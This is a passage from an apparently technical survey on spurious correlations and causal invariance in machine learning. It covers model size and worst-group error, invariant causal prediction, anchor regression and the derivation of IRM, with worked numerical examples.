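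*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) provides evidence from photographs. In a network trained on Waterbirds, the part of the output that came from the background settled much faster than the part that came from the bird. The paper also proves that the spurious feature grows faster early in training if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ measures how often the spurious feature accompanies its class. The factor $2\alpha - 1$ matches the initial growth rate $2p - 1$ in the linear example. At 95% agreement, the spurious feature has to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature to grow faster. This proof applies in the neural-tangent-kernel regime, an approximation in which the network behaves almost like a linear model, so it says less about the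 Waterbirds network than the measurements do.

The training procedure can change which feature prevails in the long run. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that gradient descent on the full dataset favours spurious features, while SGD on small batches favours core ones because the noise from random batches destabilises reliance on a misleading feature. The argument assumes that separate parts of the network specialise in separate features, which the XOR simulations make plausible. But switching to SGD does not guarantee that the core feature prevails, since LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the spurious feature prevails under SGD too. The two claims are compatible because LaBonte and Muthukumar use large batches, which leave little noise, and their result covers a limited training period.

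High learning rates may help for a similar reason. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that they made spurious features less of a problem. One might expect the reverse from an earlier view, repeated by Ye and colleagues, that large learning rates lead networks to simple patterns and small ones to complex patterns and memorisation. In networks trained on Colored MNIST at a high rate, neurons that responded mainly to the digit's class tended to keep doing so until the end of training, while those that responded mainly to colour did not. Large updates reset the growing use of colour, presumably after the network had misclassified digits in the unusual colour.

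### Model size and the minority group

A model with enough parameters can memorise the exceptions to a spurious correlation instead of learning the core feature. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied how models perform on minority groups as they grow beyond the size needed to fit all the training data. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which the task is to classify hair as blond or not and the spurious feature is gender. They weighted each example's loss by the inverse of its group's frequency, so that small groups counted as much as large ones.

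Among ResNets of widths 1 to 96 trained on CelebA, the narrowest had an error of 25.6% on the worst test group. Wider networks fitted the training set perfectly and had a lower average error, but their error on the worst group exceeded 60%. For Waterbirds, the models were linear classifiers trained on up to 10,000 random features computed from a fixed network's output. The lowest error on the worst group, 26.6%, came with 90 features, and no model that fitted the training data perfectly got below 42.4%.

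One explanation is that training favours the feature that leaves fewer examples to memorise. Suppose there are 3,000 training examples and the spurious feature misleads on 10% of them. A model that uses an almost noiseless spurious feature must memorise those 300. A model that uses a noisy core feature must memorise every example on which that feature misleads, which is more than 300 if this happens over 10% of the time. Memorising increases the norm of the weights, so the solution with the smallest norm then uses the spurious feature. This resembles geometric skew, but here noise in the core feature increases the number of examples that a model relying on it must memorise.

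In simulations, increasing model size stopped being harmful when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise. It became helpful when the groups were equally large, or when the spurious feature was sufficiently less informative than the core one. Sagawa and colleagues prove that a linear model's worst-group error can reach at least two thirds when added noise features allow it to memorise. Their proof assumes extreme conditions, with at least 2,000 majority examples for every exception and very little noise in the spurious feature. Without the added noise features, the reweighted model's error stays below a quarter in a comparable case.

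The linear analysis also explains why reweighting stopped working. Once a linear model can separate the training data, the weighted and unweighted losses lead to the same max-margin classifier, but removing majority examples changes it. Cutting CelebA to equal groups left only 3.4% of the data, yet a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

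Ordinary training involves no reweighting that a larger model could undo, and Sagawa and colleagues found that models trained this way did badly on the worst group at every size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested ordinary training across several families of image and language models and found that larger models were never worse on the worst group. Size often helped models that had been pretrained on other data. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Larger pretrained models also did better on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, but size made little difference on CelebA. Networks trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse as they grew.

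In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) prove that adding parameters to random-feature models always improves performance on the minority group. They assume that the relation between inputs and label differs between groups, whereas Sagawa and colleagues analyse models that can rely on either a core feature that works in every group or a spurious one. Neither theorem covers deep pretrained networks.

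Later experiments on pretrained models showed that class balance matters too. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, report that larger models generally do better on the worst group, but only with suitable class balancing. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, sampling the smaller class more often raised worst-group accuracy at first, but over long training runs it collapsed to about the level without balancing. The researchers believe that the models overfitted the few exceptions within the smaller class, which appeared repeatedly in training. Discarding examples from the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA, but on Waterbirds it lowered worst-group accuracy because it removed many of the already scarce pictures of landbirds on water.

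## Which causes keep the same effect in new conditions, and which do not?

If training tends to put weight on spurious features, one possible remedy is to let a model use only the causes of the label. This worked in the regression example, where the mechanism of $Y$ was fixed by construction, but that mechanism may change in real environments.

### The invariance assumption

A structural causal model gives the label as $Y := f_Y(\mathrm{Pa}(Y), N_Y)$, where $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$ stands for its causal parents and $N_Y$ is noise that is independent of them. Suppose that a new environment $e$ changes the equations of other variables but leaves $f_Y$ and the distribution of $N_Y$ alone. Then for any values $x$ of the parents,

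$$P^e(Y \le y \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y) = x) = P(f_Y(x, N_Y) \le y)$$

Causal invariance is the claim that the distribution of the label given all its causal parents is the same in every environment, because the mechanism that produces the label from those parents does not change. For example, smoking may be twice as common in one region as in another, but if smoking is the only causal parent of a disease, a smoker has the same risk of the disease in both regions.

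The derivation assumes that the label's mechanism stays the same, that the noise is independent of the parents, and that the model has all the parents as inputs. These are empirical assumptions, and data from a single hospital cannot show whether they will hold at the next one.

Arjovsky and colleagues build the assumption into the wide set of environments described earlier. They call the interventions that produce these environments *valid*. Besides avoiding cycles and unlimited noise, a valid intervention must satisfy

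$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)]$$

Invariant causal prediction is a statistical procedure that looks for sets of variables with a stable relation to the label. Earlier work on it required the label's whole equation, including the amount of noise, to stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues let the amount of noise vary because it often does in practice and because it does not change the best prediction under squared error.

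A label with only two values does not allow this extra freedom, because its expected value is the probability that it equals 1, and that probability also determines its variance. In Colored MNIST, 25% of the labels are flipped. An environment with only 10% flipped would not count as valid, although the best guess from a digit's shape would be the same.

Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all valid environments exactly when it uses only the label's causal parents, and that such a predictor has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk. They exclude interventions that change how the label depends on its parents, because arbitrary changes to the label's equation would make prediction impossible.

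### True causes with unstable effects

Suppose a drug raises scores on a health scale by 2 points in carriers of a certain gene and has no effect in anyone else. Nobody has measured the gene, and doctors prescribe the drug without regard to it. The drug's average effect in a population is then 2 points times the proportion of carriers, which is 1.6 points where 80% of people carry the gene and 0.6 points where 30% do.

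The drug is a true cause of the score in both populations, and a well-run randomised trial in the first would correctly estimate an effect of 1.6. Applying this figure to the second population would overestimate the benefit by one point per patient. A larger trial in the first population would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Once the gene is measured, the relation becomes stable. Let $T$ be 1 for patients who take the drug and $G$ be 1 for carriers, and suppose that nothing else about the score differs between the populations. Then

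$$Y := 2TG + N_Y$$

holds in both. The gene is a causal parent of the score, so a model that uses the drug alone does not have all the parents, and the invariance claim never applied to it.

A cause can also have a constant effect on the label but an unstable association with it, if an unmeasured variable influences both the cause and the label. Suppose a different drug adds 2 points to every patient's score, and half of all patients are severe cases, who score 5 points lower than mild ones given the same treatment. In one hospital, doctors assign the drug at random, and treated patients score 2 points higher on average. In another, doctors give it to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Severe cases then make up 80% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated ones, so the difference in average scores is $2 - 5 \times 0.6 = -1$. A model that predicts the score from treatment alone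 would learn opposite rules in the two hospitals, although the drug works equally well in both. Adding severity as an input would again make the relation stable.

The mechanism that produces a label changes when people change the labelling rule. If one hospital records high blood pressure from a reading of 140 and another from 130, a patient with a reading of 135 gets a different label at each. The reading causes the label at both hospitals, but a model would also need information about which threshold the hospital uses, and more measurements of the patient would not provide it.

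Features can therefore be causes or non-causes of the label, and their relation to it can be stable or unstable:

| Kind of feature | Example | In a new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable cause | The drug together with the gene | The same combination has the same effect |
| Unstable cause | The drug alone, with the gene unmeasured | The average effect changes with the proportion of carriers |
| Stable non-cause | Moonlight as a predictor of tides | The association persists because the moon affects both |
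| Unstable non-cause | Grass as a predictor of cows | The association weakens or reverses |

Only an unstable feature that does not cause the outcome is spurious as defined earlier. An unstable cause can reduce accuracy just as much, but it is often better to measure what its effect depends on than to remove it from the model. Removing the drug, for example, would discard real information about the patient.

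### Invariance as a matter of degree

The table's division into stable and unstable is a simplification, since every relation holds under some changes and few hold under all of them. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, develop this idea in the philosophy of explanation. One of their examples is a rule for the height of a plant, given the water $X_1$ and fertiliser $X_2$ it receives and unknown sources of error $U$:

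$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U$$

The rule may correctly predict what happens if a gardener waters somewhat more. It fails if the gardener gives the plant most of its water on the last day of the growing season, or uses a high-pressure hose that damages it. For Hitchcock and Woodward, a generalisation must hold under at least some interventions on its own variables to explain anything. Generalisations that meet this condition can be more or less invariant, and the more invariant ones give deeper explanations.

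A generalisation can be more invariant because it holds for a wider range of values or because it depends less on how those values came about. The plant rule would depend less on how the total amount of water came about if it used the amount in each week of the season instead. A generalisation can also be less sensitive to background conditions. Galileo's law of falling bodies relates the height of a fall to its duration, but it holds only near the surface of the Earth. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they also apply on Mars.

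Hitchcock and Woodward argue that a generalisation is sensitive to background conditions because it leaves out a variable that the outcome depends on. In the drug example, that variable was the gene. The effect of 1.6 points held only when 80% of the population were carriers, and including the gene turned that background condition into an input.

They also point out that in biology and the social sciences, simple rules based directly on data are often more accurate within their own domain than deeper theories that apply more widely. The regression example has the same trade-off.

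### What stability across observed environments can show

Even if a relation is the same in every environment that developers have observed, it may not be causal, and it may not hold in the next environment.

A relationship can stay the same across conditions without being causal. Moonlight predicts tides equally well at many times and places but does not cause them. Arjovsky and colleagues mention physical laws such as the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which holds across experimental conditions although it is hard to say which of its variables causes which. In the medical example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, where regions differed only in how much people smoke, the probability of disease given both smoking and coughing was the same in every region, although coughing is an effect of the disease. A model with no inputs, which always predicts the average label, is also invariant if that average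 does not change.

A relationship's stability across the observed environments is also weak evidence that it will hold in environments that differ in other ways. Hitchcock and Woodward note that any true generalisation survives many irrelevant changes, such as a change in the price of tea in China. Splitting one dataset at random into two "environments" is just as irrelevant a change, because grass will predict cows equally well in both halves.

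Even when environments differ, a combination of unstable features can look stable because their changes cancel out. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and background and lighting each equal the label times some strength, plus noise of a fixed size. In one country the strengths are 1 for background and 2 for lighting, and in another they are 2 and 1. Each feature's relation to the label changes between the countries, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both, so its relation to the label stays the same. In a third country where both strengths are −1, the sum indicates the wrong label.

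Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call this problem *fake invariance* in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance*. They argue that a function of the spurious features can combine with the invariant features so that the label no longer depends on the training environment, even though the spurious part can still change in other environments. They say the main cause is having too few training environments for the number of spurious features. In the example, data from the third country would have exposed the problem.

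Hitchcock and Woodward describe an analogous case in physics. Galileo's law can be written as $h = at^2$, where $h$ is the height of the fall and $t$ its duration. Now consider the contrived law

$$h + (h - h_0)(h - h_1)\cdots(h - h_n) = at^2$$

The contrived law agrees with Galileo's at each of the heights $h_0, \dots, h_n$, because one factor is zero there. It generally fails between those heights. Experiments at only those heights could not distinguish the two laws.

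Conversely, a poor choice of environments can make a stable cause look unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable may destroy the invariance of interest. In an example where 20% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have a disease, 90% of people with the disease cough, compared with 10% of people without it. If researchers treat people who cough and people who do not as two environments, 69% of smokers have the disease in the first and about 3% in the second. Smoking has the same effect on everyone in this example, but its effect appears to change because the researchers split the data by coughing, which is an effect of the disease.

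### Predicting effects from causes, and causes from effects

So far the label has mostly been an effect of some of the inputs, which makes the task *causal*. In an *anticausal* task, such as diagnosis from symptoms, the label is a cause of the inputs. This distinction goes back to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012). Arjovsky and colleagues report Schölkopf's view that $P(Y \mid X)$ often stays the same across environments when $X$ is a cause of $Y$, but often varies when $X$ is an effect.

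The reason is that different parts of the distribution correspond to mechanisms. If $X$ causes $Y$, then $P(Y \mid X)$ describes how nature produces the label, and a change in how common the inputs are leaves it alone. If $Y$ causes $X$, the mechanism is $P(X \mid Y)$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}$$

which depends on how common each label is, as in the earlier pneumonia example.

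Image recognition is hard to classify as causal or anticausal. *Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a dialogue in which two fictional students, Eric and Irma, disagree about this. Irma recalls a lecture in which Schölkopf called MNIST digit recognition anticausal, because the concept in the writer's mind causes the pixels. Eric replies that most supervised learning is causal, because people produce the labels by looking at the pixels, and the model is meant to imitate those people. Datasets often combine several annotators' judgements to make the labels close to deterministic. If annotators everywhere follow the same process, $P(Y \mid X)$ is stable.

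Irma accepts this for annotated data and sees it as one reason ordinary training works so well. But she points out that some labels don't come from the input. For example, a model may have to predict a tumour biopsy result from an X-ray of the same patient. The tumour affected both the X-ray and the biopsy result, but the laboratory obtained the result without looking at the X-ray.

The students are partly talking about different labels. If a digit's label is the number the writer meant to write, the task is anticausal. If it is the number an annotator read, the task is causal. The two labels agree for most digits, but the distinction matters when conditions change. A new group of writers with different handwriting changes how intentions produce pixels, while a new group of annotators with different instructions changes how pixels produce labels.

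Even if Eric is right, a stable labelling process does not stop a model from relying on spurious features, as the example of the cow on the beach shows. He acknowledges that ordinary training can fail when a new environment contains inputs unlike those in training, or when the model has too little data or capacity.

### What stays fixed under different causal structures

If the stable part of the distribution depends on the causal structure, a method that enforces the wrong kind of stability may do harm. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, work out which kind of stability suits each causal structure. One of their examples is a network used at 11 clinics in Thailand to screen retinal photographs for diabetic damage. Its performance differed between clinics, and possible reasons included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent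 use of pupil-dilating eye drops.

Wang and Veitch call such influences *spurious factors of variation*, $Z$. These are unobserved causes of the input that do not cause the label but are statistically associated with it. For instance, staff might be more likely to leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight. The association comes from an unobserved common cause $U$ of $Z$ and the label. Only the distribution of $U$ differs between environments:

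$$P_e(X, Y) = \int P_0(X, Y, Z \mid U)\,P_e(U)\,dZ\,dU$$

Here $P_0$ is the same everywhere, so all causal relations stay the same while the association between $Z$ and the label varies. The invariant part of the input, $X_{\text{inv}}$, is whatever would have been the same if $Z$ had taken another value. In the retina photographs, it includes the damaged blood vessels but not the brightness of the image.

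Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal graphs fit this description, and that each implies a different kind of stability:

| Causal structure | Example | What is the same in every environment |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | The disease affects the photograph of the retina | $P(X_{\text{inv}} \mid Y)$ |
| Confounded outcome | A reader judges whether a product review is helpful | $P(X_{\text{inv}})$ |
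| Confounded descendant | Medical tests reflect both causes and effects of a disease | $P(Y \mid X_{\text{inv}})$ |

In the confounded-descendant case, $X_{\text{inv}}$ consists of exactly the label's causal parents, and the best predictor based on it is best in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for this case. IRM is a training objective that seeks a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment.

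For anticausal tasks, stability of $P(X_{\text{inv}} \mid Y)$ is not quite enough, because the best prediction also depends on how common each label is. But nothing else can go wrong. If a model $f$ uses only the invariant part, its risk in a new environment $e'$ is

$$R^{e'}(f) = \mathbb{E}_e\!\left[\frac{P_{e'}(Y)}{P_e(Y)}\,\ell(f(X), Y)\right]$$

Suppose that a model misses 20% of patients with the disease and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. Its overall error is 5.75% if 5% of patients are ill and 6.5% if 10% are. The error reaches 12.5% only at a clinic where half of the patients are ill. Wang and Veitch consider limited label shift common in practice, so they expect invariant representations to be useful for many anticausal tasks.

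The confounded-outcome case has no such guarantee. In Wang and Veitch's example, a cheerful reader is more likely to call a review helpful, and book reviews may attract more cheerful people than reviews of electronics. The hidden factor affects the label, so the relation between text and label can differ between types of product even after a model has discarded everything spurious. The drug with an unmeasured gene poses the same difficulty for prediction. They write that a stable predictor may still exist if the hidden factor's effect simply adds to that of the inputs. If the gene raised everyone's score by 2 points with or without the drug, the drug's own effect would be the same in both populations.

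Requiring the wrong kind of stability can make a method reject a useful feature. Suppose 10% of patients at one clinic and 30% at another have damaged retinas, and a feature detects the damage perfectly. The feature will be present in 10% of the first clinic's photographs and 30% of the second's. A method that requires features to have the same distribution at every clinic would reject it, although it is the best feature available. A method that compares the clinics separately for patients with and without damage would keep it.

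Wang and Veitch find the same sensitivity in IRM. For an anticausal task, IRM needs a correction that gives the labels the same frequencies in every environment. Wang and Veitch report that this correction is critical even in the toy example of the original IRM paper. Balancing the labels changes the causal structure that the method assumes, but practitioners often do it without reporting it and may regard it as a technical detail.

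As evidence for their theory, they cite earlier comparisons in which methods that stabilise $P(X_{\text{inv}} \mid Y)$ did better than methods that stabilise $P(X_{\text{inv}})$, on tasks they classify as mostly anticausal. They compared the theory with these results after the results were known, so the agreement supports it less than a successful prediction would.

Their theory also identifies one approach that does not depend on the causal structure. Developers can vary the spurious factors artificially, for instance by brightening and darkening the retina photographs, and train the model to give the same answer each time. This recovers the ideal invariant predictor if the variations cover every value of $Z$ and never alter $X_{\text{inv}}$. Developers can rarely ensure either condition, because they may not know all the spurious factors, and a change that is harmless in one task can matter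 in another. For example, changing the colours in a photograph of a bird may make it look like a different species.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

A feature can be invariant and still predict poorly. In *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023) therefore also require a causal feature to be sufficient and necessary. It is *sufficient* if its presence brings about the label, and *necessary* if the label would be absent without it. Their example uses pictures of cats and treats parts of the animal as causes of the label. A cat's feet are sufficient but not necessary, because some pictures show a cat whose feet are out of view. Pointed ears are necessary but not sufficient, because foxes have them too. A short mouth is both sufficient and necessary for telling cats from foxes.

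To measure this, Yang and colleagues use the *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS), a concept from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a feature that is present ($c$) or absent ($\bar{c}$) and a label of 1 or 0,

$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(Y_c = 1,\; Y_{\bar{c}} = 0)$$

where $Y_c$ is the label that a case would have if something set the feature to $c$. No one can observe the same case both with and without the feature, so the PNS is not directly measurable. Under two conditions, however, it equals a difference that ordinary data reveal:

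$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) - P(Y = 1 \mid C = \bar{c})$$

An invented dataset has 100 pictures of cats and 100 of other animals. The cat's feet are visible in 60 of the cat pictures. Of the other animals, 50 are foxes with pointed ears, and none of the 100 has a short mouth.

| Feature | Share of cats if present | Share of cats if absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's feet | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
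| Pointed ears | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Short mouth | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In a new environment where cats sit in long grass and only 20 show their feet, the difference for feet falls to 0.56. If foxes make up 90 of the 100 other animals, the difference for ears falls to 0.53. Neither change affects the difference for the short mouth.

The first of the two conditions is *exogeneity*, which means that the label has the same distribution whether the feature is set to a value or observed to have that value. It fails when an unmeasured cause affects both the feature and the label. In the hospital that gave its drug mainly to severe cases, treated patients scored lower than untreated ones, even though the drug helped everyone.

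The second condition is *monotonicity*, which rules out a feature that produces the label in some cases and prevents it in others. Suppose that half of patients recover only if they take a drug, 30% recover only if they do not, and 20% recover either way. In a randomised trial, 70% would recover with the drug and 50% without it, a difference of 0.2. The true PNS is 0.5, but the difference is smaller because the patients whom the drug harms offset most of the benefit in the averages.

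## How do invariance methods look for predictors that stay valid?

A predictor that uses all of the label's causal parents stays valid in any environment that doesn't change the label's mechanism. Developers rarely know which variables are the parents, so invariance methods compare data from several environments and look for relations to the label that are the same in all of them.

### Testing sets of measured variables

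Invariant causal prediction (ICP) does this for data whose columns are meaningful variables, such as a patient's age or the activity of a gene. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that some set $S^*$ of the variables has the same relation to the label everywhere. In the linear case, every environment $e$ satisfies

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$$

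The weights $\gamma^*$ are zero for variables outside $S^*$. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the variables in $S^*$. The label's causal parents form such a set if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than the label. We don't need to know which variables those interventions changed.

ICP then takes three steps:

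1. For every subset of the variables, test whether the regression of the label on that subset is the same in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail the test at a chosen significance level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data, then checks whether the residuals (labels minus predictions) have the same mean and variance in each environment.

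Consider a variant of the earlier regression example. The noise in the label and the noise in its effect $X_2$ always have variance 1, but the variance of the cause $X_1$ is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. There are four subsets to test:

| Variables | Best rule and its error if $\mathrm{Var}(X_1) = 1$ | Best rule and its error if $\mathrm{Var}(X_1) = 4$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, error 2 | 0, error 5 | Discard |
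| $X_1$ | $X_1$, error 1 | $X_1$, error 1 | Keep |
| $X_2$ | $0.67X_2$, error 0.67 | $0.83X_2$, error 0.83 | Discard |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$, error 0.5 | $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$, error 0.5 | Keep |

The two remaining subsets have only $X_1$ in common, so ICP reports $X_1$ and leaves out $X_2$, even though using both variables also gives a stable rule here. That rule is stable because the environments do not differ in how the label produces $X_2$, which is also why smoking and coughing together predicted disease equally well in every region.

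If the assumptions hold, the reported set $\hat{S}$ comes with a guarantee:

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee holds because the test wrongly rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$, and as long as $S^*$ is kept, the intersection contains only variables in $S^*$. Errors on other subsets then cannot add a false cause, so ICP needs no correction for the number of subsets it tests.

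The guarantee limits false discoveries, but ICP may still find no causes. If the environments are too similar, the empty set passes the test, so the intersection is empty. This would happen in the example if the environments differed only in the noise of $X_2$, because the label would have the same distribution in both. Peters and colleagues prove that in linear models with Gaussian noise, a separate intervention on each variable other than the label is enough to identify all the parents. In some graphs, one intervention on a single parent is almost always enough.

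In simulations of 100 such models, ICP kept its rate of false discoveries below 5%, while the rates of all competing methods reached 40% or more in some models. ICP was less successful at recovering the exact set of parents. It was the best method for this in 23 of the 100 models, while a method designed for non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

Computing time is a further limitation, since the number of subsets doubles with every added variable. With 13 variables there are 8,192 subsets, and with 30 there are more than a billion. Analysts can limit the search to small subsets, or first use an ordinary regression method to select a few promising variables. If they select variables first, the guarantee also depends on whether the selection kept the true causes.

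Peters and colleagues used data with 13 attributes to study which American high-school pupils went on to earn a bachelor's degree. They divided 4,739 pupils into two environments by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college. This division is safe because the distance came before the degree and so cannot be an effect of it, unlike the cough in the earlier smoking example. Of the 8,192 subsets of the attributes, 1,565 passed the test. Only two attributes had a clear effect across all of those 1,565 subsets. High scores on an achievement test raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it.

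No one knows the true causes in that case. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) describes this as a general problem, because analysts can rarely check a causal claim with the data they have. Yeast experiments allowed a check. They measured the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. Peters and colleagues withheld the strain that lacked a given gene, predicted which other genes that gene affected, and then checked the predictions against the withheld strain. They counted a prediction as correct if the predicted gene's activity in that strain fell in the top or bottom 1% of its normal range.

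ICP made eight testable predictions, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and each of four other methods got only one or two of its top eight predictions right. Eight is a small sample, and the success rate depended on the settings. With a looser requirement on how well the model had to fit, 9 of 21 predictions were correct.

### Protection against shifts of limited size

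The causal predictor that ICP looks for stays valid under arbitrarily large interventions. But as the regression example showed, an unstable feature can still be worth using if its link to the label changes only moderately. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets developers choose how large a shift to protect against.

Their method uses an *anchor* $A$, a variable that influences the data from outside, such as the hospital or laboratory batch that an example came from. Let $P_A$ denote the part of a quantity that a linear regression on the anchor explains. If the anchor is the hospital, $P_A$ of the residual is the average residual at each hospital. With all variables centred on zero, the weights minimise

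$$\mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^\top b))^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y - X^\top b))^2\big]$$

Anchor regression adds the error within hospitals to $\gamma$ times the error between them. With $\gamma = 1$, the sum is the usual squared error, so the result is ordinary regression. As $\gamma$ grows, the average residual has to be closer to zero at every hospital. In the limit, the result is the *instrumental-variable* estimate from econometrics. This equals the causal effect if the anchor influences the label only through the inputs and is unrelated to unmeasured causes of the label.

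Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with an anchor that equals +1 or −1 with equal probability and an unmeasured variable $H$ that affects both the input and the label:

$$X = A + H + N_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + N_Y$$

$H$ and the noise terms have variance 1. Raising $X$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit, so the causal weight is 1. Ordinary regression gives $X$ a larger weight because $X$ also carries information about $H$. Minimising the objective gives

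$$b = \frac{4 + \gamma}{2 + \gamma}$$

which is 1.67 for ordinary regression and 1.29 for $\gamma = 5$, and approaches 1 as $\gamma$ grows.

Suppose that in a new environment a constant shift $t$ takes the place of $A$ in the equation for $X$. The mean squared error is then

$$E(t) = (1-b)^2(t^2 + 1) + (3-b)^2 + 1$$

| Method | $t = 1$ (as in training) | $t = 2$ | $t = 3$ | $t = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
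| Ordinary regression ($\gamma = 1$) | 3.7 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Causal weight ($\gamma \to \infty$) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Ordinary regression has the lowest error for shifts up to about 1.5, anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ for shifts between 1.5 and 3.5, and the causal weight for larger ones.

In this example, the training objective equals $E(t)$ at $t = \sqrt{\gamma}$, which is the largest error over all shifts up to that size. Minimising it therefore gives the smallest possible worst-case error for shifts of up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$, or about 2.24 when $\gamma = 5$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models. It holds even if the anchor directly affects the label or its unmeasured causes, although the method cannot then recover the causal weights.

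The guarantee covers only shifts in directions in which the anchor moved the training data. If hospitals differ in their patients' ages but all use the same scanner, a large $\gamma$ gives no protection against a new scanner. The causal weight is also vulnerable to shifts in $H$. If $H$ shifts by $t$ in the example, the average prediction is off by $(3 - b)t$, so the causal weight of 1 does worse than ordinary regression for a shift of any size.

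Anchor regression also takes much less computation than ICP. Analysts take the part of each variable that the anchor explains, multiply it by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, and then run an ordinary regression.

### Learning features from images and text

ICP and anchor regression need inputs that are meaningful variables. In a photograph, the inputs are pixels, and no subset of pixels corresponds to the shape of a cow in every picture. A method for images has to learn which features to compute before it can test whether their relation to the label is stable.

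Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for this purpose. They also wanted to allow the amount of label noise to vary between environments. In their regression example, the causal rule has an error of 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, so ICP would reject it.

IRM divides a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It then looks for a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every training environment:

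$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments and $w \circ \Phi$ is the complete model. For the usual loss functions, the best classifier predicts the expected label given the features. The constraint therefore requires this expected label to be the same in every environment:

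$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

This condition must hold for every feature value $h$ that occurs in both environments. A representation that records only the animal's shape can satisfy it, but one that records grass generally violates it if grass is a stronger sign of a cow in one country than in another.

The constraint makes this problem hard to solve because checking one candidate representation requires finding the best classifier for it in every environment. Developers would have to repeat this after every small change to the representation, and training a neural network involves many thousands of such changes.

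### From IRM to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that gradient descent can optimize. The obvious penalty is the squared distance between the classifier $w$ and the best classifier for each environment, but it works poorly. In the regression example with $\sigma^2 = 10$, suppose the representation consists of $X_1$ and $cX_2$, where $c$ controls how much of the spurious feature it contains. The desired classifier puts a weight of 1 on $X_1$ and 0 on $cX_2$.

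At $c = 0$ this classifier is optimal, so the penalty is zero. But at $c = 0.01$ the best classifier needs a weight of about 91 to make up for the tiny feature, and the penalty is about 8,300. Gradient descent cannot reach $c = 0$ because the penalty grows as $c$ approaches 0.

A better penalty measures how far $w$ is from satisfying the equations that define the best linear classifier. For squared error, it is

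$$\left\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e] \right\|^2$$

In the example this equals $100c^2$, which falls smoothly to zero as $c$ does.

Rescaling can still lower the penalty without making the model any more invariant. Halving all the features and doubling the weights in $w$ leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, and repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero.

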